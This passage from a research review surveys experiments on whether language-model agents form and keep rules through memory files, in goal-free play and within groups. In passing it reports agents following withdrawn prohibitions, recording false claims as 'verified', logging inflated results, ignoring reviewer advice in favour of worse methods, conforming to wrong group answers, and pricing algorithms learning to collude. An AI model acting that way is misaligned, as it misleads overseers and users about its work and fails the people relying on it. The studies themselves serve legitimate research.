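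The agent practises with up to three programs and revises its file after each one. The first program usually fails, and the feedback then reveals one more member of B8, Thai Airways, and one non-member, ITA Airways. For the test, the agent writes another program, which has to handle founding members that never appeared in feedback, such as United Airlines, and seven non-members.

An agent can pass practice by listing Lufthansa and Thai Airways as exceptions in its file, but it will then wrongly count United in the test. An agent that has written "founding members of Star Alliance" instead will leave United out. Only the second agent has a rule in the sense used here, because its file covers cases it has not met.

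The benchmark has 20 sequences of tasks, with categories ranging from NATO members to cytotoxic medicines. Each sequence has four levels, and each level adds a hidden category and keeps the earlier ones. The test at each level has five inputs. One input contains unseen members at level 1, two do at level 2, and so on. An agent that only keeps lists should therefore score 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% on the four levels, or 50% on average, however long its lists become.

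### Checking what the model knew beforehand

The test works only if the model can name the airlines that founded Star Alliance but doesn't bring up the alliance until the feedback points to it. Qiu and colleagues checked every category with four probes on GPT-6-Luna, the OpenAI model behind most of their agents. Two of the probes include a fixed text that the researchers call the lesson. It explains that labels stand for well-known named groupings and how to use the feedback to find the right one, but it doesn't name any groupings.

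| Probe | What the model receives | What it has to do | Explanation this removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | The candidate values, one round of feedback and the lesson | Name the category and sort at least 80% of the values correctly, on average | The agent fails because its model doesn't know the members |
| Hidden | The label and one example | Fail to identify the category | The agent succeeds without the feedback |
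| Learnable | Practice feedback without the lesson | Assign between a sixth and two-thirds of the unseen members to the category | The task is trivial or hopeless |
| Solvable | Practice feedback and the lesson | Sort at least 80% of the remaining values correctly | The feedback doesn't determine the answer |

The researchers also ran agents that received no feedback, using GPT-6-Luna and four other models. For each model, at most 4 of the 80 level scores were above what a list-keeper would get.

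With these checks, an agent can't do well by remembering corrected cases, because the test uses different ones, and it can rarely do well by guessing. But success still depends heavily on prior knowledge. The model already has the list of Star Alliance's founders, so the agent only has to learn that B8 refers to it.

### Lists from one model, categories from another

Here are the results without the lesson, averaged over the four levels. The GEPA method rewrites the agent's main instructions. In the "raw history" condition, the agent has no file to revise, and its prompt includes every earlier practice program with its feedback.

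| | GPT-6-Luna: accuracy | GPT-6-Luna: unseen members left out | GPT-6-Sol: accuracy | GPT-6-Sol: unseen members left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updates | 47.8% | 1% | 32.5% | 6% |
| Raw history | 52.3% | 20% | 70.3% | 68% |
| ACE | 52.5% | 12% | 78.3% | 68% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 52.8% | 12% | 78.5% | 76% |
| GEPA | 49.5% | 6% | 58.8% | 48% |

With GPT-6-Luna, the agents gained at most 5 points from their files, and rewriting experience into notes seems to have lost information that the raw history kept. But the raw history also led the agent to leave out 18% of the non-members by mistake, compared with 4% to 8% for the three methods in the table. Each condition ran only once per sequence, so small differences between methods mean little.

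The files explain the low scores. In ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet, 91% of the files held only the values seen in practice or nothing usable about the label. One ACE playbook included an instruction to go by "the exact airline value, not by name similarity". Consistent with this, ACE left out the member revealed in practice 92.5% of the time but the unseen members only 12.2% of the time.

Two members and one non-member are little evidence, so the agents might keep a list just out of caution. To test this, Qiu and colleagues revealed another member from the second attempt onwards, so that a list written after the first attempt failed again. The agents just added the new member to the list. They left out the one still-unseen member 4% to 14% of the time, about as rarely as before. With the raw history, that figure rose from 20% to 42%.

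GPT-6-Luna could often have made the inference. When the researchers gave it the same feedback in a single prompt and asked directly, it assigned 44% of the unseen members to the right category. Adding the lesson to the step where the agent revises its file raised the three methods' accuracy by 14.5 to 16.5 points.

GPT-6-Sol, a stronger model, did much better without the lesson. Its ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet files named the category or listed its members 58% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-6-Luna. Its accuracy without updates was unusually low because it guessed at broad categories, such as airlines based in Europe, and left out too much, so some of its improvement came from feedback correcting these guesses. But the share of unseen members it left out also rose from 6% to around 70%, which shows that it learned categories too.

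A failure to learn rules may therefore come from the model rather than the memory system. A researcher who tested ACE only with GPT-6-Luna could easily have concluded that written memory produces lists of exceptions. A few systems failed with both models for reasons specific to each system. Training-Free GRPO, for instance, draws lessons only from groups of attempts with mixed results. Its attempts at each task all failed, so its file stayed empty.

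Qiu and colleagues interpret the gap between the models as a difference in how well they learn, but it could also be a difference in what they expect. The most useful part of the lesson for GPT-6-Luna was the statement that labels stand for well-known named groupings. On its own, it raised ACE by 19 points and Dynamic Cheatsheet by 13. The whole lesson added only 3 to 5.5 points for GPT-6-Sol, which would be consistent with that model already assuming something similar. Barrett's jays, which were biased towards linear orderings, raised the same issue. The probes establish which members of a category a model knows, but not which kinds of category it finds natural. A test with categories that appear on no published list would help to show whether GPT-6-Sol is better at finding rules in general.

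The choice of categories also favours GPT-6-Sol somewhat, because the Learnable probe removed any category that GPT-6-Luna could mostly work out from feedback, but no probe removed the categories that GPT-6-Sol could mostly work out.

### Testing saved copies of the memory

A file that works today may stop working after the agent revises it a few more times. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, follow individual skills through later revisions. Their benchmark, EvoPathBench, uses short trading episodes in markets that combine real and simulated prices. It has six families of task, including one in which prices keep moving in the same direction and another in which they return to an underlying value.

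Each agent goes through five learning episodes and may revise its memory after each. The researchers save a checkpoint before the first episode and after every revision, then test a frozen copy of each checkpoint on held-out episodes. The learning episodes come in one of three orders:

- **Accumulation:** All five belong to one family. The tests include similar episodes and episodes with changed conditions, such as different opponents.
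- **Interference:** Two episodes from one family precede three from other families. The test is whether the agent can still do the first kind.
- **Reversal:** Three episodes follow one relation and the last two follow the opposite one. The test is whether the agent adapts to the new relation.

Every method goes through the same episodes in the same order, so differences between methods can't be due to the order of practice, which mattered in Rubruck and colleagues' experiment with cartoon bugs.

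At each checkpoint, Lin and colleagues make two comparisons:

gain = score with the current memory − score of an agent that never updates

memory effect = score with the current memory − score of the same agent with its memory switched off

The gain measures the whole effect of learning, and the memory effect measures how much of the agent's performance depends on its saved memory. The two could differ a lot in an agent whose weights also changed. With fixed weights they should nearly agree, because an agent with its memory switched off is almost the same as one that never updated, so any mismatch gives a rough estimate of the noise. For SkillOpt, a method that edits a document of advice, the average gain over similar and changed episodes is +0.25, but the memory effect is −0.03. Differences of two or three tenths of a point are therefore weak evidence.

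Here are five of the methods Lin and colleagues tested, with all figures in points of episode score. The gains, the extra loss and the revision figure are relative to the agent that never updates.

| Method | Gain on similar episodes | Gain under changed conditions | Memory effect | Extra loss after unrelated learning | Improvement after two contrary episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | +1.60 | +0.54 | +1.24 | −0.21 | +0.28 |
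| Trace2Skill | +0.82 | +0.29 | +0.45 | −0.48 | +0.23 |
| SkillOpt | +0.76 | −0.27 | −0.03 | +0.53 | +0.41 |
| SkillGrad | +0.56 | −0.38 | +0.01 | −0.22 | +0.62 |
| Single-Evidence Memory | −0.46 | −0.17 | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.72 |

SkillBoost, which compares several revisions before saving one, generalised best. SkillOpt and SkillGrad improved on episodes like those they had practised but did worse than the baseline when conditions changed, which suggests that what they had learned was too specific. Longer files didn't help much. SkillOpt kept its gains with the shortest files, while SkillGrad wrote longer ones and ended slightly below the baseline overall.

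The retention measure counts falls in score and ignores rises, so random variation looks like forgetting. The baseline agent never updates and has no memory to lose, yet its score on the interference test was lower after the fifth learning episode than after the second in 23.6% of cases, because a model's choices vary from run to run. Subtracting the baseline's average loss corrects for this only if the method's scores vary as much as the baseline's. A memory that made the agent more consistent would seem to prevent forgetting even if the agent had learned nothing. SkillOpt's forgetting is probably real, though, because its score fell less often than the baseline's but by more when it did, an average of 5.6 points against the baseline's 3.1.

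No method reliably revised its rules. Single-Evidence Memory had the highest figure in the last column, perhaps because it can replace a rule after one contrary episode, but none of the revision effects was statistically significant after Lin and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Fast revision is also not always desirable. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) uses tests from research on human memory and argues that memories with more support should be harder to overwrite.

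### What switching the memory off can't show

In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), a robot-control agent built on GPT-6-Astra inserted a peg in nine of ten scenes with its written working memory and in one of ten without it. This memory-off test shows that the agent depended on its memory, but not which part of the memory it depended on. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a correct answer can come from the right memory, an irrelevant one, the model's own knowledge or a superficial overlap of words.

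One way to test whether an agent uses the content of its memory is to swap the memory instead of removing it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) did this with robot-control models that had to remember a colour. Replacing the memory with one of a different colour changed the outcome in 14.2% of cases, compared with 13.1% for another memory of the same colour and 11.9% when the researchers altered the stored numbers by the smallest possible amount. The behaviour was sensitive to almost any interference with the memory, so the experiment didn't show that the colour itself mattered.

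For the maze agent, a researcher could replace "never enter blue corridors" with "never enter grey corridors" and leave the rest of the file unchanged. If the agent then avoids grey corridors and enters blue ones, its behavior depends on the sentence's content. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) applies a similar test to four memory systems, altering the raw records of past attempts and the condensed lessons separately.

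### Rules that outlive their reason

A written prohibition can remain in use because nobody checks whether it still applies. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave language models six notes inherited from earlier work at a business. One note described a targeted discount that had gone badly and prohibited using it again. In some runs, a later record had withdrawn the prohibition, but the note still included it. Before deciding how to respond to a competitor's price cut, the model could look up the records behind two of the six notes.

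In the first experiment, with six models, agents looked up the prohibition in 20% of episodes, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random. When Nakayashiki rewrote the same note without the prohibition, agents looked it up in 67% of episodes. In runs where a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition, 77% of decisions followed the outdated note.

The old rule lasted because of where the agents looked, not because they were stubbornly attached to it. When the checks they chose led them to the newer record, they followed it in all 32 cases. Redirecting one of the two checks to the prohibition raised the number of up-to-date decisions from 34 to 145 out of 150, and ten further models showed the same pattern. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the agents left a record unchecked instead of a corridor unvisited.

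The neglect also depended on how many checks the agents had. They looked up the prohibition in 5% of episodes with one check, 17% with two, 42% with three and 89% with four. So a researcher measuring how firmly an agent holds a written rule has to make sure the agent has seen the evidence against the rule. Nakayashiki also supplied the notes, so the experiment is about how prohibitions persist and doesn't show agents forming any.

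### Rules written too broadly

The agents that kept lists wrote rules that were too narrow, but rules that are too broad are also common. Suppose the maze agent wastes time in one blue corridor and writes "avoid side corridors". The note will help in mazes where side corridors are dead ends and hurt in mazes where one leads to the exit.

In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested lessons that agents had written after single episodes. They used four kinds of case: the original episode, new cases where the lesson should help, cases that looked similar but called for something else, and tasks the agent could already do. Many lessons helped with the new cases but did harm on the similar-looking ones. Broadly worded lessons did more harm than specific ones, and adding a condition to a harmful lesson could keep much of its benefit.

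Their own system therefore treats a lesson as a hypothesis. Each lesson states when it applies, what the agent should do, what result to expect and how to check for it. The system tries the lesson temporarily and saves it only if it helps on target cases, rarely fails on difficult cases chosen to expose its weaknesses, and does little damage to existing abilities. In one run, the system saved 104 of 380 candidates. It rejected another 101 that helped enough on the target cases, because they failed on 23% of the difficult cases. Without the difficult cases, the share of saved lessons that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%.

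Passing this check is still modest evidence. By default, the system uses 16 difficult cases and tolerates a 5% failure rate, so it rejects a lesson after a single failure. At the 95% confidence level, a lesson that passes all 16 could still fail on up to 17% of such cases.

A rule can also become too broad as an agent learns others. In CLR-Bench, Dynamic Cheatsheet with GPT-6-Sol correctly kept 99.4% of the first category's non-members just after learning that category. By level 4, after three more categories, that had fallen to 77.5%, while the share of unseen members it left out barely changed. A retention test that used only members would have missed that the agent now wrongly left out many non-members. Tests of the maze agent's prohibition should likewise include corridors that the agent ought to enter.

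### The instruction to write rules

None of these controls removes the most basic confound: the agents write rules because they are prompted to. The update step typically instructs the model to reflect on what went wrong and write down what it should do in future. REINS prompts GPT-4o for a driving rule in a fixed format. Rules in the resulting files are therefore expected, and they can't show that an agent would form any without being prompted.

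The wording of the request also affects what kind of rule appears. Qiu and colleagues split their lesson into two parts. One instructed GPT-6-Luna to decide which class the feedback indicated and apply it to new values. With this instruction, 76% of the ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet files still held only the values from practice or nothing about the label. The other part stated that labels stand for well-known groupings, and 52% of the files then named the category or listed its members. Changing only the lesson's heading, from "VERIFIED LESSON" to "UPDATE NOTE", lowered Dynamic Cheatsheet's accuracy from 68.3% to 53.8% and raised ACE's from 67.0% to 72.0%.

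In another variation, GPT-6-Luna received the statement about well-known groupings at level 1 only. On levels 2 to 4, ACE then scored 75%, 58% and 39%, compared with 64%, 44% and 23% when it had never received the statement. The statement continued to have an effect through the agent's file. If the agent is the model plus its file, it had internalised a way of interpreting labels, although that way came from the researchers.

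The rules in CLR-Bench are not self-imposed either, because the task text tells the agent that each label stands for a real-world category, and applying the category correctly raises its score. A better test of whether agents form their own rules would keep the tasks and the file but change the instructions. One group could be told to write lessons, as usual, a second could be told to record only what happened, and a third could be given a blank file with no instructions about what to put in it. If agents in the third group wrote prohibitions that the task didn't require, and changing the wording of those prohibitions changed what the agents avoided, a request to write rules could not explain their behavior.

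## Observing agents that are given no task

When an agent has a task, it could be adopting almost any rule to help with that task. Some researchers therefore remove the task and watch what the agent does. They need another way to tell whether a rule is unnecessary, because there is no task to judge it against.

### Unnecessary obstacles

The philosopher Bernard Suits offered a standard in *The Grasshopper* (1978) by defining playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his fuller definition, the player pursues a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid more efficient ways of reaching it, such as carrying the ball there by hand, and the player accepts them only because they make the game possible.

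A researcher can check most of this from behaviour. The agent has to be visibly pursuing a goal and passing up an easier way to reach it. The maze agent's avoidance of the blue corridor fails this test because the corridor leads nowhere, so staying out makes nothing harder. The avoidance would pass if the researcher opened the far end of the corridor onto the exit and the agent knew about the shortcut but still walked the long way round.

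This is stricter than the definition of a self-imposed constraint, which doesn't have to make anything harder. The extra strictness is useful because indifference can't easily explain a restriction that makes things harder for the agent. The rest of the definition, the player's reason for accepting the rules, is much harder to observe.

### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put a coding assistant in control of a body on a simulated island. In their main experiment, 13 separate agents each ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for thirty hours with no objective or score. The island had raised platforms, the tallest called the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received text descriptions of their surroundings and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things.

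Every hour, the system cleared the agent's context and returned the island to its starting state. The agent's files remained, including a log of events, a document of knowledge and techniques, and any programs it had written. Its weights never changed, so it could carry information from one hour to the next only in these files.

The team watched recordings and listed recurring activities, such as building a tower or bowling. Claude Opus 4.7 then divided each transcript into spans of at least five minutes and labelled each span from the list, with extra labels for resting and for working on files. A fixed list makes runs comparable but limits how much variety the analysis can find.

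The runs differed a lot despite their identical starts. Eight agents reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in hour 2 and the latest in hour 30. Four built a tower at least ten cubes high. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform, and in each of 25 consecutive sessions it drew a figure on the ground, such as an anchor or a butterfly.

Cloos and colleagues looked for four signatures of play, which they took from research on people and animals:

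- **Self-made rules:** the agent sets itself unnecessary restrictions or challenges.
- **Recurrence with variation:** it returns to a finished activity in a changed form.
- **Make-believe:** it treats objects as something else. Agent 10 laid out cubes as a clock face and, at 16:00, stood where the hour hand would point.
- **Goals held lightly:** it sets goals for the sake of the activity and readily changes or drops them.

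The clearest self-made rule came from agent 1 in hour 29. It had built a monument called "Cathedral" and surrounded it with eight cubes it called "sentinels". After hopping from one cube to another, it announced that it would try to go all the way round without touching the ground, and then did so. Walking would have been easier, so the rule meets the observable part of Suits's criterion.

It is still only one episode, near the end of one run. Nobody tested whether the agent would apply the rule to a different monument. A game's rules normally lapse when the game ends, so the sign that this one had lasted would be that the agent followed it again the next time it played.

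Agent 10 provided stronger evidence that an agent can hold itself to a rule. It had logged 50 cycles of juggling two cubes, then noticed that all 50 had taken 2.4 seconds, less than the roughly 2.6 seconds a single throw takes to come down. Its program had been grabbing the cubes again just after letting go. The agent withdrew the record and tried again with a proper wait between catches, completing ten cycles in 30.7 seconds. The instructions in its memory file required it to correct disproved beliefs, which could explain the withdrawal, but they didn't require another attempt.

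### A prohibition that was a mistake

Agent 12 went thirty hours without climbing, and its memory file suggests that it believed it couldn't climb. The agent recorded as "verified" that a jump lifts the body by only about 0.02 metres, and it added the advice "Don't waste time trying to walk onto mesas", meaning the raised platforms. Other agents climbed them by jumping and moving in quick succession. In a log of agent 12's movements alone, its failure to climb would look like a strict prohibition.

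Agent 12 probably stayed down because it had noted that climbing didn't work and, because of the hot stove effect, didn't find out otherwise. It wasn't declining an easier or more interesting option that it knew it had, so its avoidance of climbing wasn't voluntary in Suits's sense.

The memory file's template also called for entries like this one, with a suggestion to record each mistake with its cause and a "preventive rule". The agents had no task on the island, but they had been instructed to write rules, like the agents with written memory in the previous section.

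### Testing the diaries by editing them

The files alone can't show that agent 12's advice kept it off the platforms or that the other agents had learned the techniques they described. Cloos and colleagues therefore gave the 13 agents four measurable goals, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 new agents whose memory files contained only the templates.

| Goal | After thirty hours on the island | New agents |
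|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire quickly, without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar overall, but two agents managed only 4 cubes | All built higher than 4 cubes |

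The researchers then deleted particular items from three agents' files. Agent 2 had written that throwing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes. After they deleted every mention of this, its average number of towers fell from six to two, the most that the island's original twelve cubes allow. Its scores on the other three goals didn't change.

Agent 7's file contained the false claim that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing worked better. Deleting this claim made the agent's tallest tower higher. Agent 1 had learned to jump before throwing. When the researchers deleted that lesson, landing a cube on the Spire took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds, but the agent got more objects onto the Spire than before, probably because it went back to placing them by hand.

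These edits are much better evidence than the diaries, because a language model can easily describe a technique it will never use. Each edit changes only one item in the file, so a change in the score on the matching task suggests that the item affects how the agent does that task. Agent 7's improvement is especially helpful because general disruption to the file would be expected to lower scores.

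The evidence comes from three selected agents, with five runs before and five after each edit. With samples that small, the test the researchers used can't give a p-value below 0.008 (2/252), even if the two sets of scores don't overlap. A strict correction for all twelve comparisons would require 0.004, so none of them could pass it. The effects are large and mostly appear where one would expect them, so they are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

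The bigger limitation for research on rules is that the edits removed techniques and a factual belief, but no self-imposed constraint. The same method would work on agent 12. Researchers could delete its sentences about jumping and see whether it climbs.

### What the setup contributed

The agents' instructions included a file called SOUL.md, which described them as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. This description could explain much of the variety in their activities. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without this file and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is fairly good evidence that the description wasn't the main source of variety. But the researchers didn't compare how often the agents made rules for themselves, and these five agents still had the memory templates.

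Whenever an agent ended its turn, it received an automatic request to continue doing whatever it wanted. The hourly resets also kept agents active. Before the team introduced them, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The experiment therefore can't show that agents left alone would stay busy for thirty hours.

The resets probably also encouraged variation. Each hour, the agent found a fresh island and a record of everything it had already made. Agent 12 checked its list of figures and chose a shape that was not on it.

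Agents behave very differently in other settings. *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave ten models material from public-service scenarios, with instructions that left the task open. Most runs (80.3%) were idle, and only 18.7% produced a document or a self-chosen task. In 32.4% of runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, compared with 1.2% in a sandbox without the public-service context. An island full of movable objects may prompt agents to play, just as office files prompt them to wait for an assignment. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) argues more generally that an agent's self-chosen goals are always constrained by its implementation or its prompt.

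Human writing about play is harder to rule out as the source of the agents' challenges. Basketball and bowling come from people, and agent 1's rule resembles the children's game of crossing a room without touching the floor. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the island was new and the agents learned things about it that helped them later. Six agents discovered that a throw made during a jump goes higher, which the researchers hadn't known. But learning how throws work on the island is weak evidence of where the habit of inventing challenges comes from.

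Researchers could investigate this by placing new agents with blank memory files beside the same monument and its eight cubes. If many of them started hopping round it, agent 1's experience would explain little about the rule, but it would be a more plausible cause if almost none did.

### When a language model is the judge

A language model judge also searched the records for play. It found 682 episodes in 23 runs: 495 in the 13 Claude runs, 75 in five runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 112 in five runs of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model. These totals are not a count of self-imposed constraints alone, because the judge's instructions put any new goal the agent set for itself in the same category as an invented rule. Agent 1's decision to climb the Spire, for example, qualified even without a restriction on how to climb it.

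To compare three Claude models over ten hours, Claude Opus 5 graded episodes from 0 to 100 on each signature. The scale for rules was closer to Suits's criterion. For example, an agent that required a ball to bounce exactly three times before each attempt at a target would earn 50 points. Agents running Opus 4.7 accumulated about five times as many points on each signature as agents running the smaller Haiku 4.5, with Sonnet 4.5 in between.

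Part of that gap could arise because the researchers added up the scores of all episodes, so an agent that did more could collect more points. The judge may also have favoured a familiar writing style, since the researchers removed model names from the transcripts but left each model's wording. They told the judge to score only visible actions in the world, which should reduce this bias if the judge complied.

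The GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents did a narrower range of activities than the Opus agents. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded laying out a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents also ran in different coding programs from the Claude agents, so the model may not be the only cause of the difference.

Judges can disagree badly on vaguer questions. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, had six models rate the records of 18 agents for signs of conscious experience, on a scale from 1 to 10. The correlation between raters was only 0.23. For the same records, GPT-5's average rating was 1.6 and Claude Sonnet 4's was 6.9. Judges should agree more often about whether an agent followed a rule, but it would be sensible to add a second judge from another developer and have people rate a sample.

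A short program can check some rules without a judge. For example, it could detect whether agent 1 touched the ground, because the island's recordings include the agent's position at every step of the simulation.

### Models have favourite activities

Szeider told 18 agents in their prompt that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. The agents could only write to a memory and send messages to an operator. In all six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the agents took on organised projects, while in all three with Claude Opus 4.1 they pursued philosophical questions about their own nature. One agent running xAI's Grok 4 studied creativity by imposing constraints on itself. Szeider thinks the patterns most likely come from training on human text.

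Three matching runs are weak evidence that a model always behaves the same way, because at the 95% confidence level the model could still behave differently in up to 63% of runs. Szeider also used settings that make a model usually pick its most probable next word, which would make runs more alike.

*AI Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* describes an informal experiment with similarly consistent results. The engineer changkun repeatedly gave agents a clean computer and no goal. Claude always built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid, and OpenAI's Codex always built a to-do app. changkun interprets these choices as defaults from training.

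An agent's history can also affect its behavior. In *OpenLife* (2026), the self-directed messages of six long-running agents became easier to tell apart over time, although the researchers changed the system several times during that period. The 13 agents on the island developed different habits even though they all had the same model.

### How a default can look like a constraint

In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had a task but could choose how to do it. They analysed 1,338 runs from *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test in which an agent has ten hours to train a small language model to do better on a benchmark. The agent can use any method, including reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers.

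Each agent mostly began with the same method whatever the problem. Claude Code began with supervised fine-tuning of all the model's weights in 72% of the runs where the researchers could identify the first method. Codex usually trained a small set of added weights instead (90%). This difference appeared in all 28 combinations of benchmark and starting model.

After that, the agents rarely changed their approach. The method, the data source or the sequence of training stages changed in only 74 of 3,557 transitions from one training run to the next (2.1%). This count misses some changes because the researchers often could not identify the data source. Even where they could, the source changed in only 38 of 1,401 transitions.

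On a programming benchmark, a second agent that evaluated the results recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 reviews. The main agent wrote the necessary scripts but never ran them, and trained 14 variants with supervised fine-tuning instead. Someone reading these logs could easily conclude that the main agent had a rule against reinforcement learning.

Lim and colleagues also copied three runs partway through and told the agent in each copy to switch to reinforcement learning. All three copies ended with higher scores than the originals. On school mathematics, the copy scored 65.2% and the original 47.8%. The agent could therefore have used a better method but didn't, which would meet the observable part of Suits's criterion for an unnecessary obstacle. But there is no sign that the agent avoided reinforcement learning for the sake of a challenge.

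The pattern seems to be that agents continue with whatever method they are already using, since the apparent prohibition reverses when the starting method changes. When a human reviewer steered agents towards reinforcement learning before training began, they stayed with it. In a run already using reinforcement learning, the agent ignored three suggestions to add supervised fine-tuning.

In three more copies, the researchers asked the agent to reconsider its strategy without naming an alternative, and it stayed with supervised fine-tuning every time. An agent's renewed endorsement of a restriction is therefore weak evidence that it originally chose the restriction. There was only one copy from each of three runs, and the researchers picked the branching points afterwards. Agents in other setups may also be less likely to keep to one strategy. In *RSI-Master* (2026), reports from a reviewing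 agent changed the main agent's next action in eleven episodes, spread throughout the run.

The 25 figures Agent 12 drew could have a similar origin. Each hour it read a list of earlier figures, and adding another was the obvious way to continue. It may have adopted a rule of drawing something new every session, but the record is equally consistent with it continuing the list by default.

### Telling a default from a chosen constraint

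A researcher could change the situation in ways that should affect a default, a mistaken belief and a self-imposed constraint differently:

| Change | Default habit | Mistaken belief | Self-imposed constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the agent partway through the option it avoids | Continues with that option | Leaves it, unless it sees that it works | Leaves it |
| Show the agent that the avoided option works | Little change | Starts using it | Still avoids it |
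| Make the agent break the restriction by accident | Carries on | Carries on, or learns that the option works | Counts it as a failure and tries again |
| Remove the restriction's stated purpose | Little change | Changes only if the belief does | Drops the restriction |

The last test is the most direct, but its results need careful interpretation. Agent 1's rule had a purpose only while the agent was trying to circle the monument. If the agent had kept hopping from cube to cube when it was just fetching materials, habit would be a better explanation than a game. Dropping the rule when it no longer served its purpose would suggest that the purpose mattered. Keeping it would be ambiguous, since people also keep rules whose original reasons have gone. The researcher also has to know the purpose, and an agent's own explanation may be wrong.

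The accidental violation test doesn't depend on that explanation. Researchers could move one of the eight cubes slightly so that agent 1 falls short on its next hop and lands on the ground. If it had made "no ground contact" a condition of success, it should restart the circle without being told that it had failed, whereas an agent that was only following a convenient path would climb back on and continue.

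## Rules that form between agents

Suppose ten agents share the maze, and after 300 episodes none of them enters the blue corridor. This doesn't show that the group has a rule against going in, because the same pattern could appear without the agents influencing one another. Each agent may have found out separately that the corridor is a dead end. Or all ten may run on one language model that tends to avoid side corridors, in which case the researcher has observed the same habit ten times.

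### Three tests for a norm

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes a way, drawn from research on animals, to identify norms without assuming that agents think like people. If every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same water hole, the landscape explains the pattern, and there is no norm about where to drink. A pattern is a norm only if the members of the group maintain it. To do that, they must be able to influence one another, and each must have a stake, meaning something it acts as if it cares about. The others must be able to add to that stake or reduce it, for example by rewarding or punishing.

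Anagnou and Salge turn this into three tests:

1. Does variation in the behaviour shrink across the group? If it doesn't, there is no shared pattern to explain.
2. Does the pattern disappear when agents can no longer affect what the others have at stake? If it does, the group was keeping it in place.
3. Do repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different patterns? If every run ends the same way, the situation fixed the outcome and the group had no real alternative.

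For the blue corridor, the tests would come out like this:

| Why all ten agents stay out | Does variation shrink? | Does the pattern disappear? | Do runs differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each finds out that the corridor is a dead end | Yes | No | No |
| All run on a model that avoids side corridors | No, they agree from the start | No | No |
| They penalise anyone who goes in | Yes | Yes | Yes, if other groups settle on other corridors |

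The third test is needed because agents can pressure one another and still reach the same outcome every time. Anagnou and Salge's example is the race for speed among trading firms, which the economist Eric Budish and colleagues analysed in 2015. The firm that reacts first to a price change takes the profit. A new cable between Chicago and New York cut a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. No firm would pay for faster links if it had no rivals, so the pattern passes the second test. It fails the third because every market with continuous trading develops the same race towards whatever speed technology allows. A firm that held back would lose to the first rival that didn't, and firms cannot punish a rival for being fast.

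Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) had reinforcement-learning algorithms set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to respond to a price cut with a temporary price war. They arrived at different prices across 1,000 runs with identical settings. Because they could punish each other, they could hold more than one price steady, and the price they reached depended on the history of the run.

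Variation between runs is weak evidence of norms by itself, because agents that never interact also differ from run to run by chance. The small models learning addition did so when only their random seeds changed. Variation supports a claim about norms only if the second test shows that the agents were keeping the pattern in place.

In the second test, it would be better to keep the sellers in competition but hide past prices, so that no seller can respond to a price cut with a price war. If the researcher removed every link between the sellers, each would become a monopolist and might charge a high price for that reason alone.

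### Norms that outlast their enforcement

Some norms survive the second test because people have internalised them. Someone who grew up among people who frowned on littering may never litter, even on an empty beach. Anagnou and Salge still count such a pattern as a norm if the same community enforced it earlier. So when a pattern persists after enforcement is removed, the researcher has to check whether that community enforced it in the past.

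A researcher can control that history experimentally. In one set of maze runs, the agents would never be able to penalise one another. In another set, they would lose that ability at episode 300 and then go on learning, as in the experiments that stop the reward for a single learner. If the avoidance never appears in the first set but lasts after episode 300 in the second, the penalties produced it and the agents have internalised it. Here too, some episodes should start inside the corridor to avoid the hot stove effect.

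A language model may also conform to a group without following a norm, which Anagnou and Salge illustrate with an experiment by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025). The model reads a question that it can answer correctly alone, followed by the same wrong answer from several other participants. It often switches to their answer. Anagnou and Salge conclude that this isn't a norm, because the other participants are only lines of text and can't react to anything the model does.

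The people who wrote the models' training text pressured one another to agree, and the models reproduce the resulting conformity. Anagnou and Salge call this an emulated regularity. It is not an internalised norm, because the models never belonged to a group that enforced one. Training the models to follow instructions reduced the conformity sharply in two model families and only slightly in two others that already conformed little. This suggests that the conformity came from the earlier training on text.

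Such a tendency could still become the basis of a norm. In simulated meetings that Bito and colleagues ran in 2026, models voted on questions with no correct answer after hearing others argue for one side. They went along with the others more often when the ballot was named instead of secret, or when the vote would count in a performance review. Five of the six models conformed in this way, acting as if others' reactions mattered to them. To find out whether a norm would follow, researchers would have to put the models in a group whose members can react to them.

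### Copies of one model agree on a letter

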